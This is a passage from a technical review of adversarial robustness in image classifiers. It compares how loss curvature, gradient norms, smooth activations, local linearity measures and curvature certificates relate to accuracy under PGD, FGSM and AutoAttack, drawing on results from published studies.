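They also checked for gradient masking, a particular risk for a method that flattens the loss near the image. With 100 PGD steps, the WideResNet's accuracy fell only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Accuracy was higher, at 44.5%, under SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from loss values without using the network's gradients.

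Such checks by a method's own developers have often been too lenient. When Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published defences, they found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, tested a published CURE network and retrained both CURE and adversarial training on a WideResNet-28-8. Their strongest attack aimed at every wrong class in turn (accuracies in percent, at 8/255):

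| Network | Clean images | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, published | 80.76 | 39.76 | 38.87 | 37.57 |
| CURE, retrained | 84.31 | 48.56 | 47.28 | 45.43 |
| Adversarial training, retrained | 85.11 | 56.76 | 53.96 | 48.79 |

CURE's robustness is therefore real. Retraining improved it by about eight points, which Qin and colleagues attribute largely to a better learning rate schedule. Adversarial training's lead over CURE shrinks from 8.2 points under the weak attack to 3.4 under the strongest, so comparing them only under weak attacks makes CURE look worse than it is.

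It is less clear whether low curvature makes CURE robust, because the penalty also shrinks the gradient. Scaling down the loss surface reduces the difference between two gradients along with the gradients themselves. On CIFAR-100, Srinivas and colleagues found that CURE lowered the average gradient norm from 19.7 to 8.9, as much as a penalty on the gradient norm did, and lowered normalized curvature from 271 to 116. CURE shows that a network can become robust without training on attacks, but it doesn't separate the effect of lower curvature from that of smaller gradients.

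How much computation CURE saves also depends on which form of adversarial training it is compared with. It needs fewer gradient computations than adversarial training with a strong attack of about ten steps. But in tests by Srinivas and colleagues, it took about 500 seconds per epoch, the same as adversarial training with three steps.

### Bounds without a quadratic loss

Srinivas and colleagues bound the change in gradient and loss without assuming that the loss is quadratic. Let M be the maximum of the normalized curvature, and let δ be a perturbation of L2 length r. Their Proposition 1 limits the change in the gradient:

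‖∇L(x + δ) − ∇L(x)‖ ≤ ‖∇L(x)‖ · rM eʳᴹ

Proposition 2 limits the change in the loss:

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ r ‖∇L(x)‖ · (1 + ½ rM eʳᴹ)

The main text of the paper omits the factor ½, which makes the bound looser but not wrong.

The exponential comes from the earlier result that the gradient norm can grow by a factor of at most eʳᴹ over a distance r. By the definition of normalized curvature, the Hessian norm at any point along the way is at most M times the gradient norm there, and therefore at most M eʳᴹ ‖∇L(x)‖. Multiplying this by r bounds the change in the gradient, and using it in the second-order term of a Taylor expansion gives the bound on the loss.

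M is not the curvature at the clean image. In the main text it is the maximum over all possible inputs. The proofs need only the maximum within a distance r of the clean image, but that still includes every point an attack of that size could reach. If the loss is quadratic, the Hessian is the same everywhere, and the bounds simplify to versions that use only the normalized curvature C at the clean image:

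change in gradient ≤ ‖∇L(x)‖ · rC

change in loss ≤ r ‖∇L(x)‖ · (1 + ½ rC)

For an ImageNet attack that uses the full budget of 4/255, the two versions of the bound are very far apart, and neither is a useful forecast. The perturbation has an L2 length of 6.1, and the adversarially trained Swin-B has an average C of 2.17. If M were also 2.17, the general bound would allow a change in loss 3.6 million times the steepest linear estimate, r‖∇L(x)‖. The one-point version allows 7.6 times that estimate. With the average gradient norm of 0.31, this is a rise of about 14, far more than seems likely for a network that keeps over half its answers under AutoAttack. These figures assume that the norms refer to pixel values between 0 and 1.

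Srinivas and colleagues conclude that low curvature is necessary for robustness, but an upper bound cannot establish this. The bound implies only that the loss changes little if the gradient and the curvature are both small. A network with higher curvature might also be robust, for example because its loss bends downwards or bends in directions that attacks do not use.

One test of Proposition 1 added random noise of length 0.001 to 0.1 to CIFAR images. The gradients of the low-curvature networks changed about a tenth as much as those of standard networks, and the change followed the trend of the one-point formula fairly closely. Attack directions would be a harder test than random noise.

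*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* has a bound that applies to the margin m instead of the loss. In this paper, Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020) prove that any perturbation that changes the label of a two-class network has a length of at least

min { R, m(x) / ( ‖∇m(x)‖ + ½ R K ) }

for every distance R, where K is the largest norm of the margin's Hessian within R of the image. If m(x) = 3, ‖∇m(x)‖ = 3 and K = 2, for example, the best choice of R guarantees a distance of 0.79, compared with 1 if the margin were linear. Like the bound by Hein and Andriushchenko, which it extends, this one does not depend on the scale of the class scores.

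This bound also requires a maximum over a neighbourhood, which takes too much computation to find during training. Mustafa and colleagues therefore assumed the margin is locally quadratic and penalized the Hessian norm only at the training image. On Fashion-MNIST, the resulting networks were more robust than those trained with a gradient penalty alone, but less robust than adversarially trained networks except at the largest perturbations.

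### When one point represents its surroundings

The one-point formulas are most useful when the Hessian changes little over the distance an attack can cover. How much it changes depends partly on the activation function. For example, the ReLU unit max(0, x − 0.01) has a slope of 1 for x > 0.01, but all its derivatives at x = 0 are 0, so they cannot be used to predict the kink at x = 0.01.

The softplus function is a smooth alternative to the ReLU, with a parameter β that sets how sharply it bends:

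s(x) = ln(1 + e^(βx)) / β

Its second derivative peaks at β/4 in the middle of the bend and fades over a distance of a few times 1/β. For β = 1, the second derivative is 0.25 both at the peak and 0.01 away from it. For β = 1,000, it falls from 250 at the peak to 0.05 at the same distance. Both functions are mathematically smooth, but the second would look straighter to someone who measured them 0.01 from the bend. Smoothness therefore helps only if the bends are wide compared with the changes an attack can cause inside the network. Srinivas and colleagues used β = 1,000 in their standard networks to imitate ReLUs.

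Low β can also limit the curvature at every input. Srinivas and colleagues prove that a network's normalized curvature is at most a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the layer's maximum curvature, which is at most β for a softplus layer, multiplied by the layer's width and by the slopes of the layers up to it. The product of slopes can become enormous in a deep network, so they trained with a simpler penalty that adds up the β values and the logarithms of the scaling factors.

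### ReLU against smooth activations on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested how much activation functions matter for gradient norm regularization, which uses only the gradient at the clean image. They took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape. The replacement reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained all versions, including the one with ReLUs, for three epochs. They then trained each for 50 epochs with gradient norm regularization or adversarial training. The table gives accuracies in percent, with AutoAttack at 4/255:

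| Training | Activation | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm regularization | ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 |
| Gradient norm regularization | GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 |
| Gradient norm regularization | SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| Adversarial | GELU | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GELU adds 23 points of robust accuracy with gradient norm regularization but only one point with adversarial training. This difference would be expected if the loss at nearby images can be predicted from the clean image only when the network is smooth, because adversarial training uses nearby images directly.

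However, the ReLU network also lost most of its accuracy on clean images. If the only problem had been kinks away from the clean image, it should have classified clean images well and failed only under attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to optimization. Training has to differentiate the gradient norm, and a ReLU network's gradient jumps, so a step that should lower the penalty may not do so. They also report similar collapses in smooth networks when the learning rate was too high or the optimizer did not adapt its step sizes. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that smooth activations make the penalty trainable, but weaker evidence that they make the gradient at a clean image representative of the gradients around it.

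### Lower curvature is not always better

If low curvature were always beneficial, the best activation function would be the straightest one that still lets the network learn. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, start from a two-layer network, where the Hessian of the output is

W₁ᵀ diag( σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂ ) W₁

Here W₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two layers, σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The Hessian is proportional to σ″, so sharper activations should give larger eigenvalues. Adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 showed this pattern.

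The effect on robustness was mixed. In one experiment, they used the function x/(1 + e^(−βx)), whose second derivative peaks at β/2, and varied β. The table gives the accuracy on attacked images at the end of adversarial training, at 8/255 (in percent):

| β | Largest second derivative | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00 | 45.24 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.15 | 48.91 |
| 2 | 1 | 69.65 | 49.60 |
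| 4 | 2 | 83.00 | 49.92 |
| 10 | 5 | 89.20 | 50.63 |

Low curvature nearly eliminates the accuracy gap between training and test images, but it does so by lowering accuracy on the training images. Robust accuracy on test images rises with curvature throughout this range.

On CIFAR-100, the apparent benefit of low curvature came from reduced robust overfitting, which early stopping would also have prevented. At the end of training, a SiLU network had 24.29% robust test accuracy and a ReLU network had 18.81%, but when Singla and colleagues (2021) chose the best epoch for each network, the figures were 25.82% and 25.91%. Leaky ReLU, which has a kink but a nonzero slope on both sides, also reduced overfitting when its two slopes were similar, so smoothness was not essential.

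*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, March 2026) extended the range up to a largest second derivative of 50. It used three families of smooth functions, including softplus and the function in the table above. Robust accuracy peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The peak stayed between these values for two architectures, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and three versions of adversarial training. The best value in the 2021 experiment, 5, also lies between them.

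On CIFAR-10, the functions tuned to a value of 7 reached 54.5% to 54.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.69% for GELU, 51.37% for ReLU and 48.08% for SiLU. Yu and colleagues (2026) trained each setting only once, so small differences between neighbouring values may be noise. The lead of about three points over GELU is less likely to be noise, especially as it appeared in all three families.

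Yu and colleagues attribute the decline below 4 to networks being too close to linear to fit the data, which agrees with the low training accuracies in the 2021 experiment. They attribute the decline above 10 to sharper curvature of the loss. But they measured that curvature with respect to the weights, and in naturally trained networks, so it is not direct evidence about the loss around an image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which studies the stability of gradient-based explanations, has a proposition that connects curvature in the weights to curvature in the input. Yu and colleagues did not measure the input Hessian, so it is unknown whether their most robust networks also have the lowest curvature at clean images.

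## When does curvature at the clean image mislead, and what predicts better?

Two networks can have the same curvature at clean images and still differ in robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured curvature for their three versions of Swin-B on 3,200 ImageNet validation images. The table adds gradient norm regularization to the two kinds of training already compared, and shows the accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255:

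| Training | Gradient norm (L2) | Hessian norm | Normalized curvature | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 28.7 | about 10⁶ | about 10⁴ | 0.00 |
| Gradient norm regularization | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 | 56.12 |

Normalized curvature separates the natural network from the two robust ones by more than three orders of magnitude, but it doesn't help in choosing between the robust networks. The adversarially trained one has slightly higher average curvature, although its accuracy under attack is 4.5 points better. The curvature difference is probably noise, since it is only 0.02 and the values have a standard deviation of about 1.8 across images, so it is less than half a standard error.

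The two networks differ more along the attack path than at the clean image. In the 1,000 images used for the path curves, their curvatures were again similar at the clean image, though slightly higher for the network trained with gradient norm regularization. The spike in that network's curvature, mentioned earlier, appeared only after a small step away from the clean image. Its height is uncertain because two power iterations can underestimate the largest eigenvalue but not overestimate it, and the underestimate may differ between the networks. But the same network also has the larger gradient norm and the higher loss further along the path, and neither measurement depends on power iteration.

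Nothing in the mathematics rules this out. Take two made-up loss curves along a path:

a(t) = 0.1 + 0.2t + 0.1t²

b(t) = 0.1 + 0.2t + 0.1t² + t³

Two loss curves can have the same value, slope and second derivative at the clean image (t = 0) and differ by only 0.001 at t = 0.1, yet reach 0.4 and 1.4 at t = 1. Derivatives at one point predict the loss at a distance only if something limits how fast the second derivative can change.

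### Overfitting to clean images

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the network trained with gradient norm regularization may overfit to the clean examples. This makes more sense if it refers to clean photographs in general, not just the training set. The penalty acts only at clean photographs, and its effect carries over to new ones, but an attacked photograph is a different kind of input. Memorizing the training set cannot be the explanation, because they measured the curvature on validation photographs, which the network never saw in training.

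Applying the penalty at attacked images instead would be a good test of whether its location explains the 4.5-point gap. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried this, but they started from the adversarially trained network and continued for one epoch. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 56.12% to 56.49%. Because the network was already robust in the relevant directions, this result is weak evidence about the effect of location.

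The gradient and Hessian norms also vary more between clean images than the averages suggest. The standard deviation of the gradient norm is 0.67 with gradient norm regularization and 0.44 with adversarial training. For the Hessian norm, it is 3.25 and 1.71. So the network trained with gradient norm regularization, which is less robust, has an unusually steep and strongly curved loss around some clean images. Normalized curvature hides this because the gradient and the Hessian tend to be large at the same images, so dividing one by the other cancels much of the excess.

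### Low curvature with steep slopes

A nearly straight loss can still be a steep one. Srinivas and colleagues attacked their ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with PGD under an L2 budget of 0.1. In this table, "softplus with weight decay" is an earlier method that combines smooth activation functions with a penalty on large weights:

| Training | Gradient norm (L2) | Normalized curvature | Accuracy under attack (%) |
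|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6 |
| Softplus with weight decay | 18.1 | 70.4 | 38.0 |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 69.5 | 39.7 |
| Gradient norm penalty | 8.9 | 89.5 | 61.1 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient norm penalty | 9.9 | 25.3 | 63.4 |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 63.8 | 64.7 |

The low-curvature network and the adversarially trained one have almost the same normalized curvature, but their accuracies differ by 25 points. Cutting the standard network's curvature to a quarter without reducing its gradients gained only about two points. The gradient norm predicts accuracy much better. The four networks with norms below 10 have accuracies of 61% to 65%, and the three with norms of 18 or more have 38% to 40%. This fits the linear estimate, in which an L2 perturbation of 0.1 raises the loss by up to 2.2 in the low-curvature network and up to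 0.8 in the adversarially trained one.

Curvature does matter once the gradients are small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient norm penalty raised accuracy even though the gradients became slightly larger. The gain was 0.8 points at a budget of 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1, 3.8 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.2. This growth fits the theory, because curvature's contribution to the loss grows with the square of the distance, while the slope's grows only in proportion to the distance. However, the design limits curvature at every input, so this result does not show that low curvature at the clean image alone would be enough.

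### When the exact Hessian is zero

In a ReLU network, the Hessian can miss the network's bends completely. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived the exact Hessian of a class score for a network with any number of layers:

∇²z = Σₗ Bₗᵀ diag( fₗ ⊙ σ″(aₗ) ) Bₗ

Here aₗ is the list of inputs to the activation functions in layer l, Bₗ contains their derivatives with respect to the pixels, and fₗ contains the derivatives of the score with respect to that layer's outputs. Every term includes σ″, the second derivative of the activation function, so the sum is zero at almost every image for a ReLU network, whether robust or fragile.

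The loss still has the softmax part of the Hessian, but that part adds no information about the network's bends. With two classes, the normalized curvature of a ReLU network reduces to

C = σ(m) ‖∇m‖₂

where σ is now the logistic function and m is the margin. At a confidently classified image, σ(m) is close to 1, so C is just the slope of the margin. Someone who compared two ReLU networks by this number would be comparing slopes under another name.

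Taking gradients at two separate points solves this problem, but then the result depends on the distance h between them. Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 along some direction up to a distance of 0.01, and a slope of 3 after that. The change in slope divided by h gives:

| Step h | Estimated curvature |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 |

Every row uses the same function. A very short step misses the kink, and a long one spreads the kink's effect over the whole distance. Kinks can also cancel each other. If the slope returned to 1 at a distance of 0.015, the estimate for h = 0.02 would be zero. For questions about attacks, it makes sense to use a step about as long as an attack can reach, and preferably to try more than one length.

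### Training that hides the attack direction

Some kinds of training produce sharp bends in the loss close to the clean images. Adversarial training with a single-step attack minimizes the loss at the image that the attack finds. A network can achieve this by becoming robust, or by bending the loss around each clean image so that the gradient there no longer points towards damaging perturbations. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) described the second outcome as a degenerate minimum and found it in Inception v3, an ImageNet network.

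That network's training had used a single-step attack towards the least likely class, with a budget of up to 16/256. Tramèr and colleagues compared it with a naturally trained version. Both misclassified 22.0% of clean images. The error rates under attack at 16/256 were as follows (in percent):

| Attack | Natural training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
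| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |

The second network seems almost immune to the attack used in its training, but its error rate more than doubles if the attacker uses half the perturbation budget for a random step and computes the gradient there. A random first step worked better against this network than a first step along the gradient. Perturbations computed on a different network, Inception v4, also caused a higher error rate (36.3%) than a single step computed on the network itself.

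This kind of gradient masking differs from the saturation in defensive distillation, where the gradients almost disappear. Here the average gradient norm was larger after single-step training (0.17) than after natural training (0.10), but the gradient's direction was less useful for finding high loss. On average, the single-step attack reached 19% of the loss of a multi-step attack after natural training and only 7% after single-step training. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

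### Catastrophic overfitting

The change can happen within a single epoch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM had been a good substitute for PGD, which takes more computation.

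They tracked how well gradients agreed across the budget with a measure called gradient alignment:

average of cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) )

Each entry of η is random, between −ε and ε. The alignment is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction throughout the perturbation budget, and it fell sharply when the PGD accuracy collapsed.

The length of the perturbation also mattered. An earlier remedy started FGSM from a random point, and its inventors thought it worked by making the attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the random start also shortens the perturbations, to an average L2 length of about seven eighths of the FGSM length. They then trained with plain FGSM, using a step of 7/255 and no random start. With early stopping, this gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with the full step. The slightly shorter step apparently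 kept the attack within the range where the linear approximation was still good. The random start helps only at smaller perturbation sizes, since training with it failed completely at 10/255.

Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, measured the change in the gradient along the FGSM direction over the full budget:

‖ ∇L(x + εg) − ∇L(x) ‖₂, with g = sign(∇L(x))

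They call this quantity curvature, although it compares two points at opposite ends of the FGSM path. During FGSM training on CIFAR-10, it rose sharply just as accuracy under PGD collapsed. It stayed small during PGD training. When they added it to the FGSM training objective as a penalty, the collapse did not occur. Training a ResNet-18 this way for 50 epochs took 106 minutes, compared with 214 minutes for 20-step PGD training.

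In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) tracked the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian at 100 training images. They cite Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for the method, so they probably also compared gradients at separate points. The eigenvalue first rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off with PGD, but with FGSM it shot up when overfitting set in and ended 100 times higher.

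They also looked for a cause by adding a faint pattern to each CIFAR-10 image to identify its class. FGSM training normally works on this dataset at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, but it collapsed once the pattern was about as strong as the budget. When they removed from the photographs whatever overlapped with the patterns, training no longer collapsed and the curvature stayed low. Their explanation is that the network increases the curvature of its loss to combine the easy pattern with more robust features. Eventually the curvature makes FGSM ineffective, and the network can then rely on the easy pattern alone. Fine detail may play a similar role in the original CIFAR-10 images. Filtering it out prevented the collapse at 8/255, raising accuracy under PGD from 0.0% to 47.0%, but did not prevent it at 16/255.

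Smooth activation functions do not prevent catastrophic overfitting either. The Swin-B that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with FGSM, the model with masked gradients mentioned earlier, collapsed after epoch 43 even though each attack started from a random point.

Measuring curvature over a finite distance therefore detects this failure, and a sudden surge in curvature during training is a good reason to distrust accuracy under FGSM. Low curvature is much less informative, as the comparison of the two robust Swin-B networks showed.

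### Checking with a loss curve

The loss curve along the FGSM direction can reveal the same problem. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and plotted the average loss against the size of the FGSM perturbation. The loss rose steadily with perturbation size after PGD training but not after FGSM training, where a larger perturbation could raise the loss less than a smaller one. A rising curve does not show that a network is robust, because naturally trained networks have one too.

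Vivek and Babu also compared the losses under FGSM and PGD. The two were similar after 4,000 iterations of FGSM training but far apart after 60,000. This comparison works only if PGD succeeds. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with added patterns, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found networks on which PGD failed as well, and only AutoAttack showed that they were fragile. They suggest that the strong curvature had misdirected PGD too.

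### The largest departure from a straight line

Instead of sampling one or two points, one can search the whole budget for the place where the linear approximation is worst. Qin and colleagues define

γ(ε, x) = max over δ within the budget of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x) |

For every perturbation δ within the budget, this gives

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇L(x)| + γ(ε, x)

The proof takes one line. The change in loss is the linear estimate plus the error of that estimate, and γ is the largest possible error. Unlike the bounds of Srinivas and colleagues in the previous section, this one needs no second derivatives and contains no exponential. Because the linear term is at most ε‖∇L‖₁, an image is safe from every attack within the budget if

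L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁ + γ(ε, x) < ln 2

For example, a clean loss of 0.1, a linear term of 0.3 and a γ of 0.1 add up to 0.5, which is below ln 2 (0.69).

Qin and colleagues measured γ at 8/255 while they trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of attack steps. The accuracies in the table are for test images under their strongest attack:

| Attack steps in training | Typical γ | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
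|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.42 | 0.00 |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.67 | 0.00 |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.70 | 45.91 |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.20 | 46.03 |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.78 | 46.14 |

Between two and four steps, γ falls about a hundredfold and the network becomes robust. Clean accuracy would have predicted robustness poorly, since it differs by only about four points across the five networks. The last three networks are almost equally accurate under attack, so the table does not show whether γ can rank networks that are already robust.

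This measure also detects nonlinearity that gradient alignment misses. In the earlier two-class example where the margin falls steadily from 3 to 0, the scores are linear, so the gradient keeps the same direction and the alignment is exactly 1, even though the gradient grows about tenfold. The linear estimate of the final loss is too low by 0.50, so γ is at least 0.50.

A measured γ may be too low, because Qin and colleagues searched for the maximum with 50 steps of a gradient method, which may stop short of it. The inequality holds for the true γ, so it is not guaranteed to hold for an underestimate. A large γ also does not have to mean that the network is fragile, because γ counts places where the loss is lower than the linear estimate as well as places where it is higher.

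The best evidence that γ matters for robustness comes from penalizing it during training. Qin and colleagues added γ and the linear term to the clean loss as penalties, a method they call local linearity regularization. With only the γ penalty and two search steps per image, a WideResNet reached 44.50% accuracy under the strongest attack, while adversarial training with two steps gave 0%. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with the full method reached 47.0% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. The full method took 7 hours to train and adversarial training took 36, on the same number of processors.

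It may seem odd that penalizing γ alone should work, since a steep straight line has a γ of zero. But the softmax makes it hard for the loss to be steep and straight at once. Qin and colleagues prove that if the scores are nearly linear and the loss nearly quadratic within the budget,

|δ·∇L(x)| ≤ √( 2γ / p_y )

up to a small error, where p_y is the probability of the true class. With γ = 0.1 and p_y = 0.9, the linear term can be at most 0.47. A separate penalty on the linear term still helped, by 1.75 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on ImageNet.

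### Random points within the budget

A cheaper measure does separate the two robust Swin-B networks. The local linearity error, which Rocamora and colleagues introduced to prevent catastrophic overfitting, uses two random perturbations η₁ and η₂ within the budget and a random mixing weight α between 0 and 1:

average of [ αL(x + η₁) + (1 − α)L(x + η₂) − L(x + αη₁ + (1 − α)η₂) ]²

If the loss is linear, its value at the mixture of the two points equals the mixture of its two values, and the error is zero. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues computed it for 10,000 ImageNet validation images at 4/255:

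| Training | Average error | Average of log₁₀(error) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 3.55 × 10⁻³ | −4.57 |
| Gradient norm regularization | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | −6.60 |
| Adversarial | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ | −6.84 |

The average error of the adversarially trained network is less than half that of the network with gradient norm regularization. This gap is about six standard errors, so it is not due to sampling chance, though the gap in normalized curvature may well have been. The measure is much less useful for single images, because the logarithms have a standard deviation of about 1.4 and the two averages differ by only 0.24.

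The errors are also far too small to explain the rise in loss under attack, because random perturbations seldom point in damaging directions. Their square roots, which measure how far the loss typically departs from a straight line, are about 0.004 for one robust network and 0.003 for the other. So this measure ranks the two networks correctly but does not predict how much they differ under attack. Ranking a single pair correctly is also weak evidence, since a random guess would be right half the time.

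### Certificates from curvature bounds

None of the measurements so far can guarantee that an image is safe, because a guarantee needs bounds on the curvature everywhere an attack could go. Singla and Feizi calculate such bounds, m < 0 < M, from the network's weights and the largest and smallest values of σ″. If f is the score of the true class minus the score of some other class, every eigenvalue of the Hessian of f lies between m and M at every possible input.

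The nearest adversarial example for that class is the solution to this problem:

minimize ½‖x − x₀‖² subject to f(x) = 0

where x₀ is the clean image. In general this is hard, because f bends in complicated ways. Singla and Feizi replace the constraint with a term ηf(x) added to the objective. The Hessian of the new objective is I + η∇²f, where I is the identity matrix. If η lies between −1/M and −1/m, all of its eigenvalues are zero or positive. The objective is then convex, meaning that it has no false minima, and standard methods can solve it. The minimum for any such η gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, and the certificate uses the best one. If the solution happens to lie exactly on the decision boundary, it is provably the nearest adversarial example. This was the case for 44.17% of images in a two-layer MNIST network, 22.59% with three layers and 19.53% with four.

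A certificate of this kind guarantees a shorter distance when its limits are loose. In the earlier example for the margin bound of Mustafa and colleagues, a limit of 2 on the Hessian norm guaranteed a distance of 0.79. If the calculation could only establish a limit of 200 for the same network, the guaranteed distance would shrink to 0.16, even though the network would be just as robust.

In deep networks without special training, the calculated limits are often very loose, so Singla and Feizi penalize them during training. On MNIST, the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified was 69.79% with two layers, 57.78% with three and 53.19% with four. A competing method, which tracks the possible range of each unit's value, certified about 45% in each case. The decline with depth suggests that the method may work poorly on networks as deep as Swin-B. Distance is another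 problem, because the certificates are for L2 distances and an L∞ attack at 4/255 on an ImageNet photograph can reach an L2 length of 6.1.

### Cost and guarantees

The table compares the methods by their approximate cost for one image and by what their results establish:

| Method | Cost for one image | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and Hessian at the clean image | A few gradients | The slope and bend at that point only |
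| Gradient change along the FGSM path | Two gradients | How much the gradient differs at the two ends |
| Gradient alignment | Two gradients per random point | Whether gradients agree in direction at random points |
| Local linearity error | Three loss values per random draw | How straight the loss is between random points |
| Search for γ | About 50 gradients | A minimum value for γ, but no guarantee of safety |
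| Curvature certificate | A convex optimization for each rival class | A safe L2 distance, often much too short |
| Strong attack | Hundreds to tens of thousands of gradients | Proof of fragility if it succeeds, no proof of safety if it fails |

A strong attack is still the best way to estimate robust accuracy, because it tests the outcome directly. But it can require a lot of computation. Qin and colleagues' strongest attack takes 200 steps towards each wrong class from each of 20 starting points, or up to 36,000 gradients for a CIFAR-10 image. They didn't run it on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, because it could have taken several days on 50 GPUs.

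A weak attack takes much less computation than a strong one but can rank networks in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training had higher accuracy than local linearity regularization under a 20-step attack (56.76% to 54.24%) but lower accuracy under the strongest attack (48.79% to 51.13%). Between the two attacks, accuracy fell by about eight points with adversarial training and only about three with local linearity regularization. Qin and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to a straighter loss surface, on which a few gradient steps already do most of the damage. Searching for γ takes about as much computation as a 50-step PGD attack, so it is more useful for judging how far to trust a weak attack's result than for replacing such an attack.
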